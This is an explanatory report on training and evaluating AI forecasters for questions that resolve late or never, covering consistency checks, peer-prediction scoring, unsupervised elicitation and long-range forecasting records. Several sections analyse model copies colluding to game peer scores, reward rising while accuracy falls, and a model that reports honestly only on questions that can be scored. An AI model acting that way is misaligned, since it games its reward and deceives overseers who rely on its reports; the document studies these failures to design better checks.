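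In their main experiment, they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting improved the model's scores on three mathematics competitions as much as training on the real answers did. Then the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They also tried many settings and four other rewards based on the model's own confidence. Nearly all eventually made the model worse, and the most stable setup lasted only about 1,000 updates.

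They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer. It changed its answer in the other three, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Strengthening each initial answer doesn't explain why a model sometimes ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding reports that He and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. Ding attributes this to the problems sharing parameters. Adding problems slows the training of each one, because each gets a smaller share of the updates. But every problem updates a shared parameter that makes "yes" more likely everywhere, so that parameter's training doesn't slow down. With more problems, a small random lean towards "yes" has longer to grow before the individual answers settle.

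In Ding's model, this lean grows while the AI says "yes" between 21% and 79% of the time. If the shared parameter affects each answer a tenth as strongly as the problem's own parameter, Ding's formula and simulations put the tipping point at about 370 problems for an AI that initially gives its preferred answers 60% of the time, and at about 1,900 for one that gives them 70% of the time. Above 79%, the lean shrinks, and adding problems doesn't cause a collapse.

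Ding tested this on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory ranked training runs by risk of collapse fairly well but underestimated how often they collapsed. Rewarding varied answers stopped the network from leaning towards a single answer, but it then failed in another way and still lost accuracy.

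These studies used mathematics problems and toy networks, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to forecasting. But the conditions for collapse look common in forecasting, because a developer would want to train on thousands of unresolved questions and the model would be undecided on many of them. He et al. see more promise in rewards from outside the model, such as running a program to see whether it works, but no such check exists for a question about 2100.

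### When half the witnesses are lying

Qiu and colleagues tested how their peer-prediction score changes as more participants lie. They used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and told one, two or three of them to give convincing false answers.

| Liars out of four | Expert: Mistral 7B | Expert: SmolLM 360M |
|---|---|---|
| One | Honest copies score higher | Honest copies score higher |
| Two | Liars score higher | Honest copies score higher |
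| Three | Liars score higher | Mixed results |

With the Mistral expert, liars won even when only two copies were lying. Each copy then had one peer on its own side and two on the other, so the number of liars alone doesn't explain the result. Perhaps the expert could predict one lie from another more easily than one honest answer from another.

The small expert's results look better in a second comparison, which switched one copy from honest to lying and held the other copies' answers fixed. The honest version scored higher overall even when most of the others lied. This is good evidence that a single liar would gain by becoming honest. It is weaker evidence about a group trained together, because its members don't change one at a time. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion and that guarantees against it need more research.

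### Defences and what they assume

The scorer can remove a whole group's reward for colluding by making the scores add up to zero. The Bayesian truth serum does this when *α* is 1, the weighting that Mytsyk and colleagues used. The group then can't raise its average by changing its answers together, though some members can still gain at the expense of the rest. Honesty can't raise the average either, so a unanimous group has no reason under this rule to abandon a false answer.

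Mixing model families works if the families make different mistakes. Qiu and colleagues tried this with honest and lying versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Small experts could again tell the honest answers from the lies even though half the participants were lying, so the score wasn't just rewarding similarity to an honest majority. This result is encouraging for models told to lie, but mixing families doesn't help with a false belief that all three learned from the same text. The studies of shared errors suggest that this problem gets worse as models improve.

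A developer can also give each copy different evidence, such as a separate set of documents. Treating the copies' answers as independent then assumes that their mistakes come from the documents and not from the model reading them. In the 10% example, suppose each copy's documents point to the right answer 80% of the time, but on one question in ten, something about the subject makes every copy say "yes" regardless of its documents. Three "yes" answers then imply a 37% chance that the answer is yes, compared with 88% without the shared bias. Ten "yes" answers out of ten imply only 18%, because a shared bias is a more likely explanation for unanimous agreement than ten accurate sets of documents.

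Rewording the question for each copy would stop the copies from using its word count to coordinate their answers, because the counts would differ. They could still answer "yes" to every question about politics and "no" to every question about science, because rewording has to keep the subject the same.

Adding a participant known to be honest helps only if the copies are scored against it often enough. Suppose its evidence is as good as the copies' own, and the scorer uses mutual information separately for each pair. Copies that count words score one bit against each other and nothing against the honest participant, while honest copies score 0.096 bits against each other or the honest participant. Counting words together therefore scores higher unless copies are compared with the honest participant more than 90% of the time. The scorer could make that comparison every time, since one honest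 answer per question is enough to score any number of copies. But a copy would then do best to predict that participant's answers, including its mistakes, and someone would still have to find an honest participant with useful evidence about 2100.

Human forecasters are the obvious candidates for separate witnesses, provided they don't just consult a chatbot. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out and found no clear sign that the community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts more than the outcomes explained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so this is weak evidence that the human forecasts stayed independent.

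Developers can also compute each model's reward from the answers of a separately trained model. A single update then can't change both models, but their answers can still converge over the course of training. If each model is rewarded simply for matching the other, and they say "yes" with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the push on the first model towards "yes" is *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)(2*p*₂ − 1). If both lean towards "yes", training will push both to certainty. If one says "yes" 60% of the time and the other 30%, the push is −0.096 on the first and +0.042 on the second, so both will probably end up saying "no", because the second model started out more certain of its answer.

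Freezing the second model stops this mutual drift, but the first model then learns to imitate a fixed set of opinions. That may still be useful if the two models know different things. In 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues trained the stronger model on labels from the weaker one, and the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models differed more. The researchers checked that improvement against known answers, which a developer training on questions about 2100 wouldn't have.

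## Can a model's answers be checked against each other?

Comparing a model's answers to different questions sometimes reveals a mistake that every copy of the model makes, which comparing the copies' answers to one question can't do. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance to a war starting in the 2040s and a 15% chance to one starting between 2040 and 2060. The longer period includes the shorter one, so we can tell without waiting until 2060 that at least one of these numbers is wrong.

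### How two answers can guarantee a loss

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that the sea will be more than a metre higher by 2100 and, in a separate conversation, 0.50 that it won't be. If the model had to trade at those prices, a trader could sell it one contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if the sea rises that far, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 either way, for a sure profit of 10 cents. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the trader could profit by buying both contracts instead.

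A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them all, whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds a test on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. The theorem states that no Dutch book exists against a set of forecasts exactly when the forecasts are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could produce all of them.

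The sure profit proves that the model has made an error, but it doesn't show where. The right numbers could be 0.60 and 0.40, or 0.50 and 0.50, or 0.05 and 0.95.

### Ten checks on real forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned ten rules of probability into automated tests. Some of these cover conditional forecasts, which ordinary scoring can't assess if the condition isn't met. For example, if a model gives a carbon tax a 0.2 chance of passing, and emissions a 0.3 chance of falling by a fifth if the tax passes, it should give a 0.06 chance that both happen.

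One way to measure a violation is to imagine a trader who corrects the forecasts and earns the resulting improvement in logarithmic score. The size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If a model gives 0.60 to an event and 0.50 to its opposite, the trader moves the forecasts to about 0.55 and 0.45 and earns 0.01 whatever happens. The logarithm makes errors near 0 and 1 count for more. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but the trader earns 0.057.

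The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with various prompts. They asked each question separately and counted any violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. The questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles and had all resolved, so the researchers could also compare consistency with accuracy. The table shows five of the ten checks. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier penalties.

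| Check | Rule | o1-mini's failures, platform questions | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same number | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | A, times B given A, equals both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
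| Expected evidence | A equals its average over B and not-B | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined correlations are encouraging, but better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on the academic test MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier penalties, not much lower than the combined correlations. A different measure of inconsistency, based on statistical tests, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

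A model can also pass some checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It also passes four others. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5, and two more that also need unequal numbers. On the news questions, the three checks it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy.

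The researchers also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Others can use these to compare models now, but no one will know until then whether the more consistent models are more accurate at that range.

### Why repairing the numbers barely helps

Making inconsistent forecasts consistent improves them, but usually by very little. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that an event will happen and 0.50 that it won't, and a developer changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The total Brier penalty on the two questions falls by 0.005 either way, from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

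If the event really has a 0.10 chance, the original forecasts were wrong by 0.50 and 0.40, which added 0.41 to their expected penalty. The repair removes only about 1% of that, because it replaces both forecasts with a value near the middle of the two, and both were on the same side of the truth.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that generated related questions for each original question, collected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts, and adjusted them to be consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

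Adjusting one question at a time doesn't guarantee consistency. If a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three wordings of the same question, averaging the first two gives 0.55, while averaging the last two gives 0.65.

### How newer models do

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on stock returns. Each model saw a stock's daily returns for the previous 60 trading days and forecast the next day's. The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a separate conversation. A program then searched for the most profitable set of bets against all 14 answers at once.

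In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the return falling in each of two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to it falling in either. The two separate probabilities add up to 0.7833, so a trader can buy a bet on each range, sell a bet on the combined range, and keep the difference of about 0.033. Andrews and Sarkar divide this difference by the three units staked, which gives 0.011. On their scale, the 0.60 and 0.50 example scores 0.05.

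The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025, with an average of 0.002. It was more coherent than the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude models, at least on this narrow task and at their default reasoning settings. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199, which is about as bad as giving 0.70 to both an event and its negation. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier penalties between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

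Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to GPT-OSS-120B's prompts, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the notes made its forecasts less coherent, and the worst increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. The incoherence was therefore mostly systematic rather than random.

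Asking all 14 questions in one conversation removed almost all the incoherence. This helps someone who wants coherent forecasts, but it weakens the test, because a model that sees the whole set can make the numbers add up without understanding the stock any better. A developer looking for errors should therefore ask the questions separately.

The same method works for distant dates. The researchers asked for the stock's return on a single trading day two, five or ten years later, assuming the company was still listed. The average guaranteed profit was 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008. This is about four times the next-day figure, but it showed no sign of growth between two years and ten. Ordinary daily price movements are a much easier subject than the economy in 2050, so the result mainly shows that the measurement is possible.

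### When revisions are predictable

A forecaster's probabilities should also fit together over time. In the earlier treaty example, a rational forecaster at 0.30 expected its next forecast to be 0.30 on average. If its forecasts tend to move in a predictable direction, the earlier ones left out something it could have taken into account. A scorer can detect this before any of the questions resolve.

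He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure one kind of predictable revision. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.) They fit a straight line through many questions:

change in forecast = *a* + *M* × starting forecast

The slope, *M*, is the Martingale Score. Suppose forecasts that start at 0.80 rise to 0.84 on average, while those that start at 0.20 fall to 0.16. The slope is 0.08/0.60, or 0.13. A positive slope means that the model's forecasts tend to move further toward the outcome it initially rated more likely. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

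The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and rated how strongly it favoured "yes" at each step. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. At 0.037, a model that starts at 0.9 rises by about 0.015 more per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.5. These changes can add up over a long argument.

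When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, six of the 18 scores were positive and none differed significantly from zero.

Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't easily explain the positive scores. If it rates a first belief too high by chance, the next rating will probably be lower, which pushes the slope down. But a tendency to read longer arguments as more confident could push the slope up. Other models' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and two people's at 0.88 and 0.72, but these raters might share that tendency.

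On forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier penalties. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero corresponded to a penalty slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 to a penalty above 0.25. So entrenchment seems to be a useful warning sign of inaccurate forecasts. But these results concern changes of mind during a single answer, with no new outside evidence, so they don't show how a model revises its forecasts over months of news.

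A developer could test that by giving a model successive months of news and recording its forecasts. The test would have to include questions that resolved during it. Suppose an event has a 0.30 chance of happening within ten years, including a 0.05 chance in the first year. The forecast should rise to 1 if the event happens in the first year, and otherwise fall to 0.25/0.95, or about 0.263, by the end of that year. The probability-weighted average is still 0.30, but a developer who looked only at questions that remained open would see a predictable fall and wrongly blame the model.

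Some faults also don't show up in the slope. If every forecast rises by 0.05, the drift is perfectly predictable, but it appears in *a* and *M* stays at zero. A model that repeats 0.30 for years regardless of the news has no drift.

### Finding labels that fit together

Consistency can also supply training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a model fresh from pretraining and a set of unlabelled statements. They search for "true" and "false" labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another, then train the model on those labels. They call the search internal coherence maximization. It gives a set of labels the score

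*α* × (sum of log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct.

The search usually starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks a statement, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score.

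The table shows how accurately models judged new examples after training on labels from three sources. The reference labels are the known answers, except on helpfulness, where they are individual people's judgements.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | Labels from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
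| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

People got about 60% on the last task, so the search can bring out abilities that human labels would miss. Wen and colleagues also used the search to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

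The method works only if the wanted concept is salient, meaning the model already treats it as a natural way to sort the examples. To show this, the researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked for the better poem in each pair. The search did no better than guessing, because nothing led the model to connect quality with the sun.

That is a serious limit for forecasting because a pretrained model may have a clear concept of a true statement, but its training data can't establish which statements about 2050 are true. The most salient difference among those statements might be how plausible they sound or how often people have predicted them. None of these tests involved future events, and the search produces yes-or-no labels rather than probabilities.

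### What the most coherent answers maximise

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model. More coherent answers take fewer bits to describe, so searching for coherence favours answers that follow a simple common pattern. Wen and colleagues use a similar score, but the model predicts each label from all the others instead of only from those before it.

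Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with an example about sauces. Suppose a model gives a 0.30 chance that someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise, the person is equally likely to put mustard or something else on burgers, and equally likely to put ketchup or something else on fries.

| Answers | Joint probability | Chance the burger answer is right | Chance the fries answer is right |
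|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise and mayonnaise | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mustard and ketchup | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Answering "mayonnaise" twice gives the most coherent pair, yet each answer is less likely to be right than the alternative. This happens because maximising coherence maximises the chance that all the answers are right together. A forecaster that predicted the next fifty years this way would choose the single most probable scenario, even if it were very unlikely, and wouldn't give a decision-maker the probabilities of the others.

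Qiu and colleagues prove that using a prior close to the true source of the answers gives the best guarantee of a certain kind on worst-case accuracy. They say this doesn't make the method the best in practice, and they offer only a conjecture about why coherence works without any correct answers. They also warn that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the questions have little in common with the model's training data. Questions about unprecedented events seem likely to fit that description.

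They deny that the search will settle on any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory, because the pretrained model's knowledge makes most falsehoods less coherent. This is a good reply for falsehoods that conflict with the training text, but a much weaker one for a mistaken expectation found in most of that text. They also leave open whether the available knowledge is enough to pick out one correct set of answers.

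### Harder tests of unsupervised methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on deliberately difficult data. They replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a method that repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples, which takes less compute and which earlier work had found about as accurate. They also tested several methods that look for a "truth" direction in the model's internal activity.

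Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on maths problems when the prompt included a distracting character who agreed with one of the two solutions. Extra punctuation and changes of tense reduced accuracy less. Nearly all the methods sorted statements from politicians and other public figures according to political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

Uneven data caused problems too. The methods had to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones, given training sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. None of the methods that relied on those training sets scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method trained on known answers to an easier task reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. Forecasting questions about whether a particular catastrophe will happen have the same imbalance, since most resolve to no.

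The researchers also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political judgements. Some methods judged the maths well, but all of them were nearly as confident about the politics. This is a bad sign for unresolved questions, where a forecaster most needs to recognise what it can't know.

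Combining methods helped in some cases but didn't reliably solve any of the problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

### Training a model to be consistently wrong

Training a model to forecast can make its answers more consistent on average but less consistent on some checks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied Paleka and colleagues' checks to an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. The average violation fell by 15%, and violations of the consequence rule fell by 67%, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%.

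A developer can instead penalise inconsistency directly. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), training with a Brier term alone cut the typical negation violation from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding a penalty for guaranteed trading profits cut it to 0.0015. The trained model also became more accurate on facts. But the paper cautions that larger models may look more coherent partly because they are "more confidently degenerate", which its measure can't distinguish from real coherence.

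Penalizing only inconsistency does not favor true answers over equally consistent false ones. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Majority-vote training can likewise lead a model to assign a probability of 1 to a wrong answer, and if it also assigns 0 to the opposite answer, it passes the negation check.

A more plausible falsehood is harder to spot. Suppose a model forecasts the rest of the century as if global warming would stop in 2040. Its probabilities for sea level, harvests and migration could all agree with one another, and a thousand more questions would only test whether its answers fit that assumption. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass if its answers were consistent. The checks would find an error only if the answers conflicted, and outcomes could show that consistent answers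 were false only for questions that had already resolved.

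## Does skill on questions that resolve carry over to those that do not?

Checking forecasts against outcomes is the surest way to find a model that is consistently wrong, so developers usually train and test forecasting models on questions that resolve and then trust them on questions that never resolve or resolve too late. For example, a developer might check that a model forecasts elections and interest rates well a month ahead, then ask it about the sea level in 2100.

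This strategy assumes that the model's skill carries over to questions unlike the ones it trained on, and that the model reports its beliefs just as honestly when nobody can score the answer. Either assumption can fail without the other. A model may honestly report worthless beliefs about 2100, or it may have sensible beliefs and report something else.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Very few people have made long-range forecasts that can be scored. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared specialists with generalists on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997, they also estimated how likely various national borders were to change. The last forecasts resolved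 in 2022.

The table shows average Brier penalties. The "true frequency" rows show what a forecaster would have scored by assigning every question a probability equal to the share of events that happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
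| Nuclear status, true frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, true frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Everyone forecast less accurately further into the future, but even the 25-year forecasts were better than always giving the event's true frequency. The nuclear specialists did better than the other forecasters at both five and 25 years. On average, they gave a 25-year probability of 0.72 to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 0.09 to those that didn't, while the others gave 0.52 and 0.13. The border specialists had no advantage at any horizon. So skill at five years seemed to carry over to 25 years within a subject, but knowing a subject well didn't guarantee better forecasts.

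This is a small study, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the specialists' five-year lead depends heavily on one event, Pakistan's tests in 1998. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 0.1, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede this meant "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

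They also fitted curves to the results and extended them beyond the 25 years of data. Just after 50 years, the extended curves show border forecasts becoming no better than always answering 50%, while the nuclear specialists still do better than that after 100. But 25 years of data is weak evidence about the next 75, and always answering 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. A forecaster who predicted no change in any country's nuclear status would have had a 25-year penalty of only 0.12.

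### Why older forecasts are hard to learn from

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence of how accurate past forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for which he was writing, wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past ones.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One from 1967 put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the true figure, but they differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so a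 wrong guess made with 50% confidence looks the same as one made with 90%.

Muehlhauser found that the organisers of long-range forecasting studies often had no definite plan to check the forecasts. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies ever checked them. The forecasters therefore had little incentive to be accurate, so a poor record might reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of ability.

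Superforecasters have much better records, but over much shorter periods. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists in a 2022 tournament on existential risk were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. The superforecasters' short-range records are a reason to side with them only to the extent that their skill carries over to questions about 2100.

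### Better forecasters with the same answer

Tetlock and colleagues' 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The last two questions don't reach their deadlines until 2047 and 2097, so they offer a small test of how well a good record on resolved questions predicts accuracy on unresolved ones.

The last two columns of the table show what each group's ten-year answer would imply if the risk stayed constant. With a 5% risk per decade, for example, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

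| Years ahead | Nuclear specialists | Others | Implied by specialists' ten-year answer | Implied by others' ten-year answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The specialists scored better for the first 25 years, but the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who was more skilled doesn't reduce our uncertainty about nuclear war by 2047 or 2097.

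The groups may have reached those answers differently. The specialists' figures are close to what a steady risk of 5% per decade would produce, while the non-specialists' figures rise much more slowly than their ten-year answer would imply if the risk were steady. This comparison is rough because the risk needn't be constant, and because extrapolating from a group's average overstates the long-range risk if its members disagree, as the non-specialists did. Still, a developer could compare a model's short-range and long-range answers in the same way as another consistency check.

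The specialists' better scores on nuclear war are also weak evidence of skill, because no war happened and so whoever gave the lower probability scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average penalty on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for everyone else. A developer who picks the model with the best record on catastrophes that haven't happened would face the same problem.

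### How far ahead models have been tested

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) measured how models' accuracy changes as an event approaches. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes live questions from the exchange Kalshi and collects models' forecasts at several times before each question resolves. Every model gets the same news summaries and current market prices.

The models and the market generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Some of the best models beat the market when the event was still relatively far off, but the market overtook them near the end because traders reacted to news faster. Excluding the last three hours, GPT-5 and the market were about equally accurate, with average penalties of 0.184 and 0.187 (each ±0.006). GPT-5 was better calibrated, with an error of 0.042 against the market's 0.069.

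A model can receive a larger penalty at longer range without having less skill there. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.70 a week before an event and 0.95 the day before. A perfect forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.21 for the earlier forecast and 0.0475 for the later one. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with market prices at the same moment. But prices for distant events can stay far from what traders believe, so this comparison is less reliable at long range, where a developer most needs it.

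The models' lead over the market is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of skill on distant events. Sport made up 76% of the 1,367 events, although Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after giving other subjects more weight. The models could also see the market's prices, so they may have beaten the market by adjusting those prices slightly. And even the forecasts made "far off" from an event were for events that resolved by October 2025, on a benchmark launched that year, so they looked much less far ahead than a forecast about 2050 would.

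More recent work doesn't close that gap. The 2026 comparison of scoring rules by Turtel's group was limited to 90 days ahead, and the start of 2050 is more than 90 times as far away. ForecastBench's resolved questions are mostly short-range too. In the Freeciv tests, models' forecasts did get worse the further ahead they looked, but they were only about events within a game. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* lists calibration under distribution shift (on questions unlike those a model has seen) as a task for future research, and it covers only forecasts that someone can verify and score.

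A developer could learn more by training a model on questions that resolve within a month and testing it on ones that take a year. If the trained model still outperformed the untrained one, that would be evidence that its skill carries over to a horizon twelve times as long. Going from one year to 25 would require the skill to carry over a further 25-fold increase, and those years could include changes that no one-year question covers.

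### One rule for scored questions and another for the rest

Even if a model has sensible beliefs about 2100, the developer can't tell from its record on resolved questions whether the model will report those beliefs.

The date in a question often shows whether anyone can score the answer soon. One model might always report its belief, while another might do so only for questions that resolve within a year. On questions that resolve later, the second model would give whatever answer people find most acceptable.

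| Question | Belief | Always reports its belief | Reports its belief only within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates next month? | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Will a pandemic kill 100 million people by 2100? | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Both models score the same on every question that resolves within a year, so training on those questions gives neither an advantage. No calibration test limited to those questions can distinguish between the models, however many it includes.

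A model could end up like the second one without any plan to deceive. Developers usually also train models on human approval, which can reward a reassuring answer about 2100. A Brier reward counteracts this for next month's interest rates by rewarding the model for reporting what it believes, but nothing counteracts it for the pandemic question.

Honesty could plausibly carry over anyway, because the same parameters produce the answers to both kinds of question. Training a model to report its beliefs about next month may therefore also make it more honest about 2100. Being honest only on questions that resolve is also a more complicated rule than being honest on all of them, and a model is unlikely to learn the more complicated rule if nothing rewards it. This argument is strongest for a model trained only on forecasting after pretraining, and weaker for a chatbot rewarded for pleasing its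 users.

A developer could partly test the argument by never rewarding forecasts of events more than 60 days away, then checking those forecasts against outcomes. If the model were calibrated on them, its honesty would at least extend beyond the rewarded questions. But a model that could distinguish questions that eventually resolve from those that never do might pass this test and still misreport its beliefs about 2100.

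### Auditing a random few

Some questions go unscored only because finding the answer is expensive. Suppose a developer asks a model to predict whether each of 10,000 published experiments would give the same result if repeated. Repeating them all might cost too much, but the developer could repeat 200 chosen at random and score only those forecasts.

Honest reporting remains the best strategy, as with any lottery unrelated to the answer. Multiplying each audited score by 50 also restores the expected reward, because 0.02 × 50 = 1. The table shows the effect for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it.

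| What the forecaster receives | Average reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on every question | −0.21 | 0.034 |
| 50 × Brier score on the audited 2%, zero otherwise | −0.21 | 3.84 |
| 50 × (Brier score + 0.21) on the audited 2%, zero otherwise | 0 | 1.68 |

The variance rises about 114-fold. Part of the increase comes from giving a negative score only when there is an audit, which makes being audited bad luck in itself. Adding 0.21 to each score removes that part without changing the best report, and leaves the variance at 50 times the original.

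Multiplying the scores preserves the expert's incentive to put in effort. In the earlier coin example, the expert bought eleven practice flips at $1 each. With only a 2% chance of being scored and no change to the scores, even the first flip would be worth just 56 cents, so the expert would buy none. If the scores were multiplied by 50, the expert would buy eleven again, as long as they didn't mind the extra risk. A developer training a model can avoid huge occasional rewards by collecting the audited questions and training on them together, provided the reward doesn't also penalize the model for its effort.

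The audits must be unpredictable. If auditors repeat only the cheap experiments, a model can learn this and give inaccurate answers about the expensive ones without penalty. The safest procedure is to choose the questions to audit at random after the model has answered. The auditors must also complete every audit they start, because if they gave up more often when the answer is yes, the scoring would depend on the outcome.

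Auditing bold forecasts more often can discourage forecasters from making them. Suppose auditors check 10% of forecasts of 0.9 or higher and 2% of the rest, with no adjustment to the scores. A forecaster who believes 0.95 has an expected score of −0.0048 for reporting 0.95 and −0.0010 for reporting 0.89. Dividing each audited score by the forecast's chance of being audited fixes this, because the expected scores become −0.0475 for reporting 0.95 and −0.0511 for reporting 0.89.

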